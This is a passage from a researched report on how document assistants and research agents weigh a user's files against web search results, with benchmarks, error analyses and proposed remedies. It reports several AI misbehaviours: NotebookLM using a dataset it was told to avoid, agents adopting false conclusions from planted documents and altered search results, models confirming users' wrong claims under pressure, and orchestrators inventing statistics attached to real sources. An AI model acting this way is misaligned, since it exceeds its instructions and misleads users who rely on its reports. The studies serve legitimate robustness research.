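In the worked example, some of the answers that became unfaithful may be true. Suppose that in 10 of the 27 cases, the document was outdated and the new answer was correct. Those cases lower fidelity but raise accuracy. A team that measured only fidelity might turn search off and leave users with outdated answers, while a team that measured only accuracy might not notice that the assistant was misreporting the documents.

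Reviewers should therefore score each answer for fidelity to the document and, separately, for accuracy against an independently checked answer. An answer such as "Your lease requires 60 days, but the law now limits it to 30" can pass both tests. *OfficeQA Pro* scores only whether the final figure is correct, so an agent gets the same credit whether it found the figure in the bulletins or on the web.

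### A smaller version for a team's own documents

A company choosing a document assistant could run a reduced version in a few days:

1. Pick ten documents that employees really use, and remove anything that mustn't appear in a search query.
2. Write four questions about each, one of each type. Where the web is meant to disagree, change the fact in a copy of the document to a plausible value that the web doesn't give.
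3. Ask each question in a new conversation with search off, then in another with search available. Save the answers and, if possible, the searches.
4. Mix up the answers and have someone mark them for fidelity and accuracy without knowing which condition produced them. Hiding the links helps, though the text may still give it away.
5. Read every pair in which the mark changed, and note where the new answer came from.

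The questions should look like the ones employees type, because a format that makes grading easier can make an assistant look more careful than it is. Walters and colleagues required most answers to end with a fixed line so that software could grade them. They found that GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 percentage points less often with the line than without it.

Forty questions are enough to find problems but usually too few to measure them. At the rates in the worked example, about five answers would get worse and one would get better. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time.

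*mimeo* (2026) ran into this problem when comparing two ways of giving an agent access to experts' writings. One method was ahead by 15 to 25 points, but with only 20 questions, the difference could still have been due to chance. Even if every answer that changes does so in the same direction, at least six must change before the probability of that happening by chance falls below 5%. Finding no displacement isn't conclusive either, because if 30 faithful answers all stay faithful after search is added, the true displacement rate could still be nearly 10%.

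A small team may learn more from reading the changed answers than from the percentages. If three of those answers repeat a figure from the same website, the team knows what to look for in its real work. If the assistant searched for something the document already stated, the document may not have reached the model properly, and turning search off wouldn't fix that.

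## What have tests of research agents and document assistants found?

Workers often face a larger version of the tenant's problem. Someone who asks how their company should respond to a new regulation needs facts from both the company's files and public sources. *DRBench*, published at the ICLR 2026 conference, tests research agents on 100 questions of this kind. Most other tests of research agents use only the web, and most tests of document assistants use only uploaded files.

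### Company files and the web together

The questions are about three invented companies: an online healthcare provider, an electric car maker and a grocery company called Lee's Market. Lee's Market also appears in the study of search queries by Gurung and colleagues. One question is how Lee's Market can use personalization to increase sales.

For each question, the researchers chose one public web page and listed the facts from it that a good report should include. They had language models invent relevant facts about the company and hid them in PDFs, spreadsheets, slides, emails and chat logs, among irrelevant text and distractors. Distractors are plausible company facts that don't help answer the question. The 100 questions have 1,093 expected facts.

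A judge model gives each report four scores:

- **Insight recall** is the share of expected facts that the report states.
- **Factuality** is the share of the report's findings that their cited sources support. A finding without a citation fails.
- **Distractor avoidance** is the share of distractors that the report leaves out.
- **Report quality** is a general rating of depth, relevance, coherence and similar qualities.

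An agent could get perfect recall by copying whole files into its report, so when scoring recall, the judge reads at most five more findings than there are expected facts. People agreed with the judge on 91.3% of 264 findings.

The table shows recall and factuality for some of the agents. "DRBA" is the researchers' own agent, which can run on different models. Some agents received the files directly, while others had to find them in the company's email, chat and file-storage applications.

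| Agent | Access to files | Insight recall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | Direct | 42.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini | Direct | 40.9% | 81.3% |
| DRBA with GPT-5 | Direct | 38.9% | 75.8% |
| Perplexity | Direct | 34.2% | 76.1% |
| DRBA with DeepSeek-V3.1 | Direct | 31.0% | 72.3% |
| DRBA with GPT-5 | Applications | 36.5% | 72.1% |
| DRBA with DeepSeek-V3.1 | Applications | 22.6% | 68.4% |
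| DRBA with GPT-4o | Applications | 16.2% | 61.4% |

Even the best agent left out more than half of the expected facts, although its sources supported most of what it wrote. All of these agents avoided more than 90% of the distractors, but that means little by itself, since a blank report would avoid all of them.

Recall fell by 8.4 points for DeepSeek but only 2.4 for GPT-5 when the models had to find the files. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

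### Do agents neglect one kind of source?

Recall differed by where the facts came from. GPT-5 found 59.7% of the facts in company files and GPT-4o found 18.2%, but none of the nine models found any of the facts from web pages.

This result doesn't show that the agents ignored the web, although it looks like the opposite of displacement. The agents got credit for web facts only if they came from the one page the researchers had chosen. On the personalization question, GPT-5 found three of the four company facts. It also reported, from outside sources, that personalization at the checkout can raise revenue by 5% to 15%. It got no credit for this because the chosen page contained different facts, such as that retailers who excel at personalized marketing grow about 10 percentage points faster than their peers.

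DRBA's instructions also favor company files. They give internal documents the "highest priority" and public sources medium priority when the agent writes its report, and they rank searches of company files above web searches. An agent without those instructions might have used more from the web.

The agents still searched too broadly. One question was how Lee's Market can benefit from FSMA 204, a US rule on tracing food. Agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of the rule itself. A tenant's agent would make the same mistake if it searched for "moving out of an apartment" when it needed a section of the D.C. Code.

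The researchers also noticed that DRBA, when run with GPT-4o, often relied on its memory or on web content instead of the important facts in the company's files. They don't report how often this happened, or whether the web content contradicted the files.

*MiroEval* offers some evidence on contradictions. In its 30 tasks with attachments, the reports from ten systems contain about 14,100 statements. The published counts, added together, show that the judge marked 74.0% of these statements right, 8.1% wrong, 14.5% unknown and the other 3.4% as "conflict". The conflict share ranged from 2.4% to 4.6% across systems.

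Conflicts were therefore fairly rare in these tasks, but a single conflict over the notice period can spoil an answer. MiroMind, the company that created the test, also made the two systems that ranked first on these tasks.

### Where errors enter a report

Many research agents divide the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a searcher summarizes web pages or extracts snippets, a researcher turns these into notes, and an orchestrator manages the work and assembles the final report. Some systems add a planner, or a reporter that writes the report one chapter at a time. Facts and citations can get lost each time one model passes text to another.

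To find out where, Hirsch and colleagues compared each model's sentences with the text that model had received, not with the original web pages. A judge model sorted the mistakes into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the text the model received doesn't fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the text supports the sentence, but only with material that has no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the model had cited material but dropped the citation.
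- **Insufficient citations:** the model kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

In one study, researchers tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. To trace each error in a final report, they started with the orchestrator and worked backward until they found a model that had made a mistake.

| System | Part | Sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
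|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes far more often than its orchestrator, but most errors in the final report were traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator because it stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher's note was already wrong and the orchestrator then dropped a citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

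Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's. Most of their other errors were citation mistakes, which make a statement harder to check but don't make it unfaithful. For TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, the share of hallucinations was 95%. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

MS-Agent's most reliable text was its summaries of single web pages, where 0.9% of sentences had a mistake. AI-Q's searcher summarized all the pages from a query together, and 62.0% of its sentences had a mistake. The systems use different models, which may explain part of the gap, but the results suggest that an agent should summarize the lease separately from the web pages. The judge's labels are also imperfect, since they matched people's labels for 38 of 50 sentences.

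*MiroEval* found a similar pattern on its 70 web-only tasks. The 13 systems it tested scored 60 to 87 out of 100 for including their main findings in the report, but only 37 to 63 for whether the report's main conclusions had support in their research.

### Losing sight of the question

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on 100 tasks each and used GPT-5 to judge whether their web research reports had any of three problems. A report could have more than one.

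| Problem | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the user's goal or instructions | 51 | 7 |
| Made claims its sources didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Overlooked a contradiction or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

According to Yu and colleagues, agents drift as the material they have collected crowds out the user's request. Unsupported claims often appeared when the agent had to fill in a section of the report without the evidence for it.

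The researchers also studied agents that search for a single answer, using 403 questions. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 174 of them, while MiroThinker-30B did so on only 18. But MiroThinker overlooked useful evidence it had retrieved on 50 questions, compared with six for GPT-5-mini. In the tenant's case, an agent that stops early might find the 30-day rule but not its exceptions, and one that overlooks evidence might miss an exception on a page it has already read.

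Newer models also leave out a lot. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to *DRBench*, measured how much of a topic a report covers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.0%. The benchmark did not measure whether reports are faithful to their sources.

Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% when it could search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The open web may not have caused the lower score, because Huang and colleagues took the expected facts from Wikipedia and the two setups also used different software.

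### Document assistants on supplied files

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three products as a journalist might use them. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, and asked each product five questions about each of three sets, containing 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents at a time, so it answered 10 questions instead of 15. One of the researchers checked every sentence in the answers.

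| Product, as tested in July and August 2025 | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) |

(The paper's text gives the first two counts the other way around, but that doesn't fit its number of responses per product.)

The products seldom invented names or numbers. More often they described a document in ways its text didn't support, such as saying it was "written for a general audience", or stated someone's opinion as fact. One response did this with a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok. Similarly, if a landlord writes that the law requires 60 days' notice, an assistant might tell the tenant that the law requires it. The tenant could find the figure in the landlord's letter and still be misled.

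NotebookLM did better than ChatGPT and Gemini, but the sample was small. If all three were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still outperform the other two by at least this much about 7% of the time. Hagar and colleagues don't say whether ChatGPT and Gemini could search the web, so some of the unsupported statements might have come from web pages.

The products have changed a lot since then. NotebookLM, for example, now uses a newer model and can run code and search the web from its chat, so the 13% figure doesn't measure how often the current version makes mistakes.

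*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested NotebookLM with Gemini 3.5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Each received 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. An earlier review by human experts had found that 18 discuss it in depth and the other 84 mention it only in passing.

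All three tools correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A tool that classified every article as substantial would also have identified all 18. As in the TikTok test, the tools tended to report more than a document contained.

Each tool then wrote a summary of the research, based on ten questions. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written each summary, found the summaries largely accurate but not very insightful.

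The researchers also asked NotebookLM to find articles itself. They told it not to use the public dataset from the earlier review, but it used the dataset anyway, so they excluded the result. This is only one case, but it shows that an assistant may use sources it was told to avoid.

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested the other two tools, Codex and Claude Code, with and without a university library login. Without the login, Codex found 42 of the 102 articles and Claude Code found 15. With it, they found 82 and 79. A search may therefore miss an important source because the tool can't access it.

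Outside researchers can't always tell why a document assistant made a mistake. In a test described in *MedDiscover*, NotebookLM answered 30 questions about ten research papers but didn't show which passages it had retrieved, so the researchers couldn't fully score its faithfulness. Similarly, if an assistant gives a wrong answer about a lease, it could have missed the relevant clause during retrieval or retrieved it and misread it.

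### What Google's win rates mean

Google published its own comparison when it upgraded NotebookLM in June 2026. According to Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, the new version beat the old one in 69.9% of comparisons on analyzing large documents and 78.2% on web research. Its average win rate across five categories was just over 65%.

A win rate measures how often evaluators preferred one answer to another, not how often either was faithful. Suppose evaluators compare the two versions on 100 questions and prefer the new one on 70. Both versions might be faithful every time, with the new one giving clearer explanations. They might also both misreport the documents on the same 40 questions, with the new one being more complete on the rest. The win rate is 70% in both cases, but the share of unfaithful answers is 0% in the first and 40% in the second.

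Even if the evaluators always preferred a faithful answer to an unfaithful one, the 69.9% would only mean that the old version was faithful and the new one unfaithful on at most 30.1% of the questions. It would not limit how often both were unfaithful.

"Accuracy & Quality", the category closest to faithfulness, combines correctness, relevance and support from the user's sources. The announcement's text doesn't give a win rate for this category. If the overall win rate is a simple average across categories, the three categories without published figures averaged about 59%, so the gains there were smaller than in web research.

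The web research category measures how well NotebookLM finds and combines web sources to add to a notebook. An assistant could do this well and still replace information from the user's own documents with information from a web page.

### What users have reported

In February 2026, users complained on Google's developer forum that NotebookLM had stopped finding material in their files after a model update. In the thread *Critical Regression*, one user with about 300 PDFs reported that when asked for an article's conclusions, the assistant said they were missing and named the wrong authors. Another user asked about the Japanese writer Fukuzawa Yukichi. The assistant said that the sources didn't mention him, although one had his name in its title, and then brought up Francis Fukuyama, whose work was also in the notebook.

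Both users got correct answers when they selected only the relevant file. This suggests NotebookLM could read the files but had trouble finding the right one among many. After a fix was announced in a later reply, both users confirmed that it worked.

A few complaints show that an update can change how well an assistant uses its sources, even when the user's documents stay the same. We can't tell from them how common the problem was, because people whose notebooks worked had little reason to post. If an assistant says that a lease doesn't mention something, a quick check is to select only the lease and ask again.

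### Which findings apply to which sources

The table shows what each system had to work with, and whether the test compared different levels of access.

| Evidence | Sources | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| *DRBench* | Documents and web | How the agent reached the files |
| *MiroEval*, tasks with attachments | Documents and web | Nothing |
| Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, web research | Web pages to add to a notebook | The version of NotebookLM |
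| Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, large documents | Documents | The version of NotebookLM |
| Hagar and colleagues | Documents; web access not stated | The number of documents |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues, reading and summarizing | Documents | Nothing |
| *MedDiscover*, NotebookLM test | Documents | The requested length of the answer |
| *Critical Regression* | Documents | Whether users selected one file or many |
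| Al Kalbani and colleagues, finding articles | Web | Library access |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Web | Nothing in the error tracing |
| Yu and colleagues | Web | Nothing |
| Huang and colleagues | Web or a copy of Wikipedia | The collection and the software, for one model |

None of these tests gave a system the same documents with web search on and then off.

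## What keeps answers faithful when search is allowed?

Switching off web search keeps web pages out of an answer, including the statute that might void the tenant's 60-day clause. Researchers have tried to make answers more faithful while keeping search on, by changing the model's instructions, its training and how the system around it handles sources. Few of these experiments included a user's own documents, so it takes some guesswork to say how well these methods would keep an answer faithful to a lease.

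### Telling the model to be careful

Yang and colleagues, who rewrote real search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, also tested three additions to the agent's instructions on six models:

- **Compare:** before answering, compare the search result with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task.
- **Verify:** if a result conflicts with prior knowledge, run one substantially different search for counterevidence.
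- **Disclose:** if the evidence is inconsistent, state the competing claims and the basis for each.

| Added instruction | Correct answers with unaltered results | Wrong answer adopted with altered results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% |

The real improvements are probably smaller than those in the table. The agents wrote their own queries, so they didn't encounter the wrong answer on the same questions each time. On questions where a model saw the wrong answer both with and without the added instruction, adoption fell by 5.3 points for "compare", 4.0 for "verify" and 2.9 for "disclose".

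The "compare" instruction reduced adoption the most but also lowered accuracy when the search results were correct. Nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models averaged about 95% either way. Qwen may have skipped many searches and answered from memory, since it received altered content on only 204 of 418 questions with this instruction, compared with 381 when told to verify.

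"Verify" barely reduced accuracy, but it mainly helped three of the models, and adoption changed by less than three points for the others. The test may also understate its value, because the researchers altered the follow-up results too, leaving the agent little chance of finding the truth. On the real web, a second search might lead the tenant's agent to the statute, or it might return more pages with the same 30-day figure.

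The effect of "disclose" is harder to judge because the adoption rate doesn't show how often the model warned the user, and an answer that gave both values without choosing didn't count as adoption.

For a lease, the "compare" instruction needs different wording. The model's prior knowledge probably agrees with the rental websites, so comparing a page with that knowledge could make the model more confident that the notice period is 30 days. Telling the model to compare each page with the lease's notice clause and report any difference would make more sense, but nobody seems to have tested that.

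### Labeling the sources

A search provider could mark its results as more or less reliable. When Yang and colleagues correctly labeled the altered results "low" reliability and told the models to consider the label, the models still adopted the wrong answer 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% when the label was "high" and 75.4% when there was no label. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a statistically significant effect.

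Naming the source made little difference either. Adoption was between 71.1% and 72.4% whether results were labeled Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X. This is surprising because Schuster and colleagues found that models favor newspapers over social media users. One possible reason is that the models in their study chose between two differently labeled sources, whereas here every result had the same label. Marking a lease "trusted" and a website "untrusted" would give the model a contrast, although such labels also had a small effect on agents' actions in the earlier test.

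Having a model judge for itself how reliable its documents are hasn't helped much so far. Liu and colleagues, who developed the conflict scores described earlier, had a model assess how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

Labels can also make a false statement more persuasive. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) presented the same wrong answer either as coming from a "verified source" or as the opinion of a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified-source wording led to more wrong answers. A product that marks every uploaded file as verified could therefore make its model more likely to accept a misquotation of the law in a lease.

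### Training the model further

Yang and colleagues also trained three models in four ways. The first two methods used examples of successful answers, and one of these included cases where a model had resisted an altered result. The third, direct preference optimization, used pairs of responses to the same altered result and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. The fourth rewarded correct answers, whether or not the researchers had altered the results.

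Preference training was the only method that reduced adoption in all three models, but only by 1 to 5 points. Training on successful answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption by about 12 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 11. Adding the examples of resistance helped only slightly. Rewarding correct answers preserved accuracy but reduced adoption in only one model.

Each method used a few hundred examples or questions, so larger training runs might do better. Training has worked on narrower problems, such as reducing the effect of repeated text and stopping queries from revealing private facts. Deciding whether a search result is true is harder because the model can't always tell from the text.

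Models may detect more than their answers show. In a related test, researchers altered some of the numbers returned by a code tool. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from a model's internal activity whether a number had been altered, even when the model accepted it. A slight shift in that activity lowered the rate at which Qwen3-30B adopted altered numbers from 58% to 45%. A stronger shift lowered it to 3%, but accuracy with correct numbers fell from 100% to 10%.

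### Separate agents for documents and the web

Another approach keeps the two kinds of source apart for as long as possible. *HierSearch*, a system for companies that need both internal documents and the web, has three agents built from the same small model. A local agent searches the document collection and a network of facts extracted from it. A web agent runs searches and opens pages. A planner decides when to call each agent and writes the answer.

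When the planner could see everything the other agents had written, it tended to copy their conclusions and repeat their mistakes. The system therefore sends it only selected evidence, using a filter that works in two steps:

1. After each search, the filter compares every returned passage with what the agent wrote next in its reasoning. It measures similarity in meaning, as semantic search does, and keeps a fixed percentage of the closest passages.
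2. From the remaining passages, it keeps those closest to the agent's conclusion. If both agents searched, it compares the passages with the two conclusions together.

Each remaining passage has a tag that shows where it came from. In the tenant's case, the planner would receive the notice clause tagged as local and the D.C. Code section tagged as web.

The filter can't detect errors in an agent's reasoning. If the web agent decided too early that the answer was 30 days, the filter would favor passages about 30 days and might discard the exception that allows a longer period.

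*HierSearch* had the highest share of exactly correct answers on all six question sets in the study. On a set that requires combining several facts, it scored 53.0%, compared with 46.5% for the best competing method and 46.0% for a single agent trained with the same search tools. Removing the filter lowered the score on that set by 2.25 points, so the filter doesn't explain most of the seven-point lead over the single agent. One likely reason for the rest is that the single agent never learned to search the web well. On another set, its web searches found the right answer for 23.5% of questions, compared with 81.25% for *HierSearch*.

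These scores measure accuracy, not fidelity to the local documents. For the general and medical questions, the researchers built the local collections from Wikipedia and medical papers and included passages relevant to the questions, so conflicts with the web were probably uncommon. When an agent's answer was completely wrong, training still gave it a small reward for trying more kinds of tools. A designer who wants an assistant to search no further when the lease answers the question might leave out this reward.

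### Letting the user decide how far to trust a source

*Don't Pick a Winner* argues that no fixed rule for resolving conflicts can suit every situation. It considers a model that has some supplied facts, called the context, and its own memory. An answer scores +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model declines. Let π be the probability that the context's answer is right, *S*₁ a rule's average score when it is right, and *S*₀ its average score when it is wrong. The rule's overall score is

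*S* = π*S*₁ + (1 − π)*S*₀.

"Always follow the context" does well when π is high and badly when it is low, while "always trust memory" can do badly when π is high. A system that is given the value of π can use whichever rule is better.

The size of a disagreement doesn't show which source is right. One method, AdaCAD, gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. In the paper's tests on questions that a Llama model could answer from memory but was given the wrong context for, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% with an ordinary prompt. Similarly, a web page that flatly contradicts the lease isn't more likely to be right than one that differs slightly.

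The paper proposes that the user set π in advance. The system estimates a probability *P* for each possible answer and then adjusts the answers that came from the context. If π₀ is the share of right contexts in its training data, the adjusted probability *P′* satisfies

*P′* / (1 − *P′*) = *P* / (1 − *P*) × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

In the experiment, π₀ was 0.25. An answer that starts at *P* = 0.5 rises to 0.96 if the user sets π to 0.9, and falls to 0.25 if the user sets π to 0.1. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

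The test used four versions of the context for each question: one with the right facts, one with a needed fact missing, one with a wrong answer, and one with both the right and wrong answers. The model first wrote notes on what it had learned about those facts in training, repeating this six times to show which notes were consistent. It then listed separately what was in the context and what it had learned in training, and a small classifier chose an answer using π.

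The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When π was set to the true share of right contexts, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama, the system scored 35.0, compared with 27.5 for the best existing method.

Writing the notes helped considerably. When the context was wrong but Qwen knew the right answer, it gave that answer 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 67.0% of the time with the notes. For Llama, the figures were 12.0% and 32.2%. This suggests that recording what one source says before answering can keep the other source from displacing it.

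The system did less well on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the model's memory was wrong 60% of the time. With Qwen, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. Increasing π to 0.99 raised its score to 8.8. A model should generally follow the supplied statute when the statute is probably right and the model's memory of the law is unreliable.

The experiment compared supplied facts with memory, so applying the idea to a lease and web pages goes beyond what it tested. One trust setting for the whole lease wouldn't be enough, because the tenant should trust the lease almost completely about its own terms but much less about what the law allows. An assistant could offer separate settings, such as "use my lease for its terms" and "use official sites for the law".

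A setting of exactly 1 would be risky because the formula would ignore all contrary evidence. For example, the tenant might have uploaded an old draft and would want to know if the assistant found signs that it was outdated.

### Answering from the documents first

These ideas can be combined in a document-first procedure. Suppose the tenant in the District of Columbia has finished the original term and now rents month to month. The lease requires 60 days' notice from the tenant but promises only 30 days' notice of a rent increase. The assistant would work as follows:

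1. **Read the lease with search off.** It writes down that clause 12 requires 60 days' written notice, quotes the clause, and lists what the lease doesn't settle, such as whether the law allows this.
2. **Save that answer.** The software stores the text where the model can't rewrite it.
3. **Search only for the gaps.** The assistant looks for the current D.C. rule and any recent changes to it. It doesn't search for what clause 12 requires.
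4. **Return to the lease if the search raises a new question.** The statute makes the rent-increase clause relevant, which the assistant couldn't have known at the start. It reads that clause and adds a second note without changing the first.
5. **Report the results separately.** The software inserts the saved answer, and the model adds the law and explains how the two fit together.

The final answer might read:

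> Clause 12 of your lease requires 60 days' written notice, but D.C. Code § 42–3505.54 limits this to 30 days unless the lease promises you at least 75 days' notice of a rent increase. Clause 15 promises only 30 days, so it appears your landlord can't hold you to the 60 days.

If the assistant finds that it misread clause 12, it should show the correction next to the saved answer, because silently replacing the text would defeat the purpose of saving it.

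No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure, so it is a design proposal. Some systems implement parts of it. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal assistant, indexes the user's documents. It also searches the web when one of its agents flags a gap in the evidence or another predicts that outside evidence would reduce uncertainty. *HierSearch* keeps document and web searches separate, and the notes in *Don't Pick a Winner* each record one source's claims before the model answers.

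One finding suggests that searching last could be risky. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents documents that supported a false conclusion. The agents adopted that conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the final write-up. Later research may have given the agents a chance to correct the earlier material. Saving the lease answer protects what the assistant reports about clause 12, but a bad web page could still distort the part about the law. The assistant should therefore check its web findings before it starts writing.

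Zhu and colleagues tested two safeguards on one research system, an instruction to verify evidence and a second agent that checked the finished report. Without either safeguard, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction lowered this to 37% to 57%, and the checking agent to 20% to 58%. Using both worked best for two models but was slightly worse than either alone for the third, possibly because the checking agent retrieved the false documents again and accepted them. An agent that checks how an answer describes clause 12 should therefore have access only to the lease.

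A judge model like the one Zhao and colleagues used could also check the finished answer for source blending. Ordinary software could confirm that the answer links the 60 days to the lease and the legal limit to the statute.

### Delay, doubt and loyalty to a bad document

Most of these methods take longer. *HierSearch* estimates that its system needs 14.8 seconds per question, compared with 10.0 for the single agent. The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* takes 5.2 seconds with Qwen. Having the model write its notes only once reduces that to 3.7 seconds but lowers the score from 45.3 to 41.6.

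The document-first procedure needs at least one extra call to the model, but it could show the tenant the lease's answer while the search continues. It also saves time when the lease alone answers the question. *HierSearch* reports that a web search takes 2.3 seconds and opening a page takes 3.2 seconds, while a local search takes about 0.04 seconds.

An assistant can also discount sources too heavily. Qwen3-30B's lower accuracy under "compare" is the clearest example. If the tenant's assistant treats every web page as doubtful, it may present the D.C. statute as just another opinion about notice periods.

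The document-first procedure has the opposite risk, that the assistant will stick to a bad first answer, as Nemotron often did in tests by Pagadala and colleagues. Nemotron repeated its earlier wrong answer in 7.5% of responses when the conversation presented that answer as a guess, and in 27.5% when it appeared as a confident statement. These wrong answers came from the model's memory, but the result suggests saving a quotation with its clause number instead of just "The answer is 60 days."

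Pressure from the user made this worse. When the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, Nemotron confirmed it 49.1% of the time. gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, though it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

The document may also be wrong, and web access doesn't guarantee that the assistant will notice. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research false documents as local sources and left its web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one such document and 54% when given three. When the three documents came from institutions with little authority, the figure was 8%. A professionally printed lease that misstates the law might therefore convince an assistant more easily than a landlord's handwritten note with the same mistake.

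### Compared with switching search off

Turning search off is faster and simpler than any of these remedies, and it completely prevents new web pages from displacing the lease. Whether that justifies losing information from the web depends on how well the assistant can answer without it.

Let *A* be its accuracy when the search results are sound, *B* its accuracy with search off, and *x* the share of questions on which the results mislead it. If it gets all of those questions wrong, search still improves accuracy as long as

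*x* < 1 − *B*/*A*.

Yang and colleagues' prompt tests used factual questions without supplied documents. For the six models tested, *A* was 94.2% and *B* averaged 52.7%, so search would be worthwhile unless it misled them on more than about 44% of questions. If the assistant can already answer 90% of questions correctly from the lease, and *A* stays the same, that threshold falls to about 4.5%. The same search tool could therefore improve answers about the law but worsen answers about what the lease says.

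*HierSearch* also shows that how much web search helps depends on the documents. Removing its web agent lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.5 points, while removing its local agent lowered it by 6.75 to 23.25. A company whose files already answer most of its employees' questions might reasonably accept the loss from leaving out web search. The tenant probably can't, because the missing information could decide whether they owe another month's rent.

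The document-first procedure turns search off while the assistant reads the lease clause, then on again to look up the statute. If it works, web results don't affect the reading of the lease, and the tenant still gets an answer about the law. But the assistant has to recognize which parts of the question depend on the lease and which on the law. The procedure also still sends queries to a search engine, so keeping search off throughout is safer for a confidential document.
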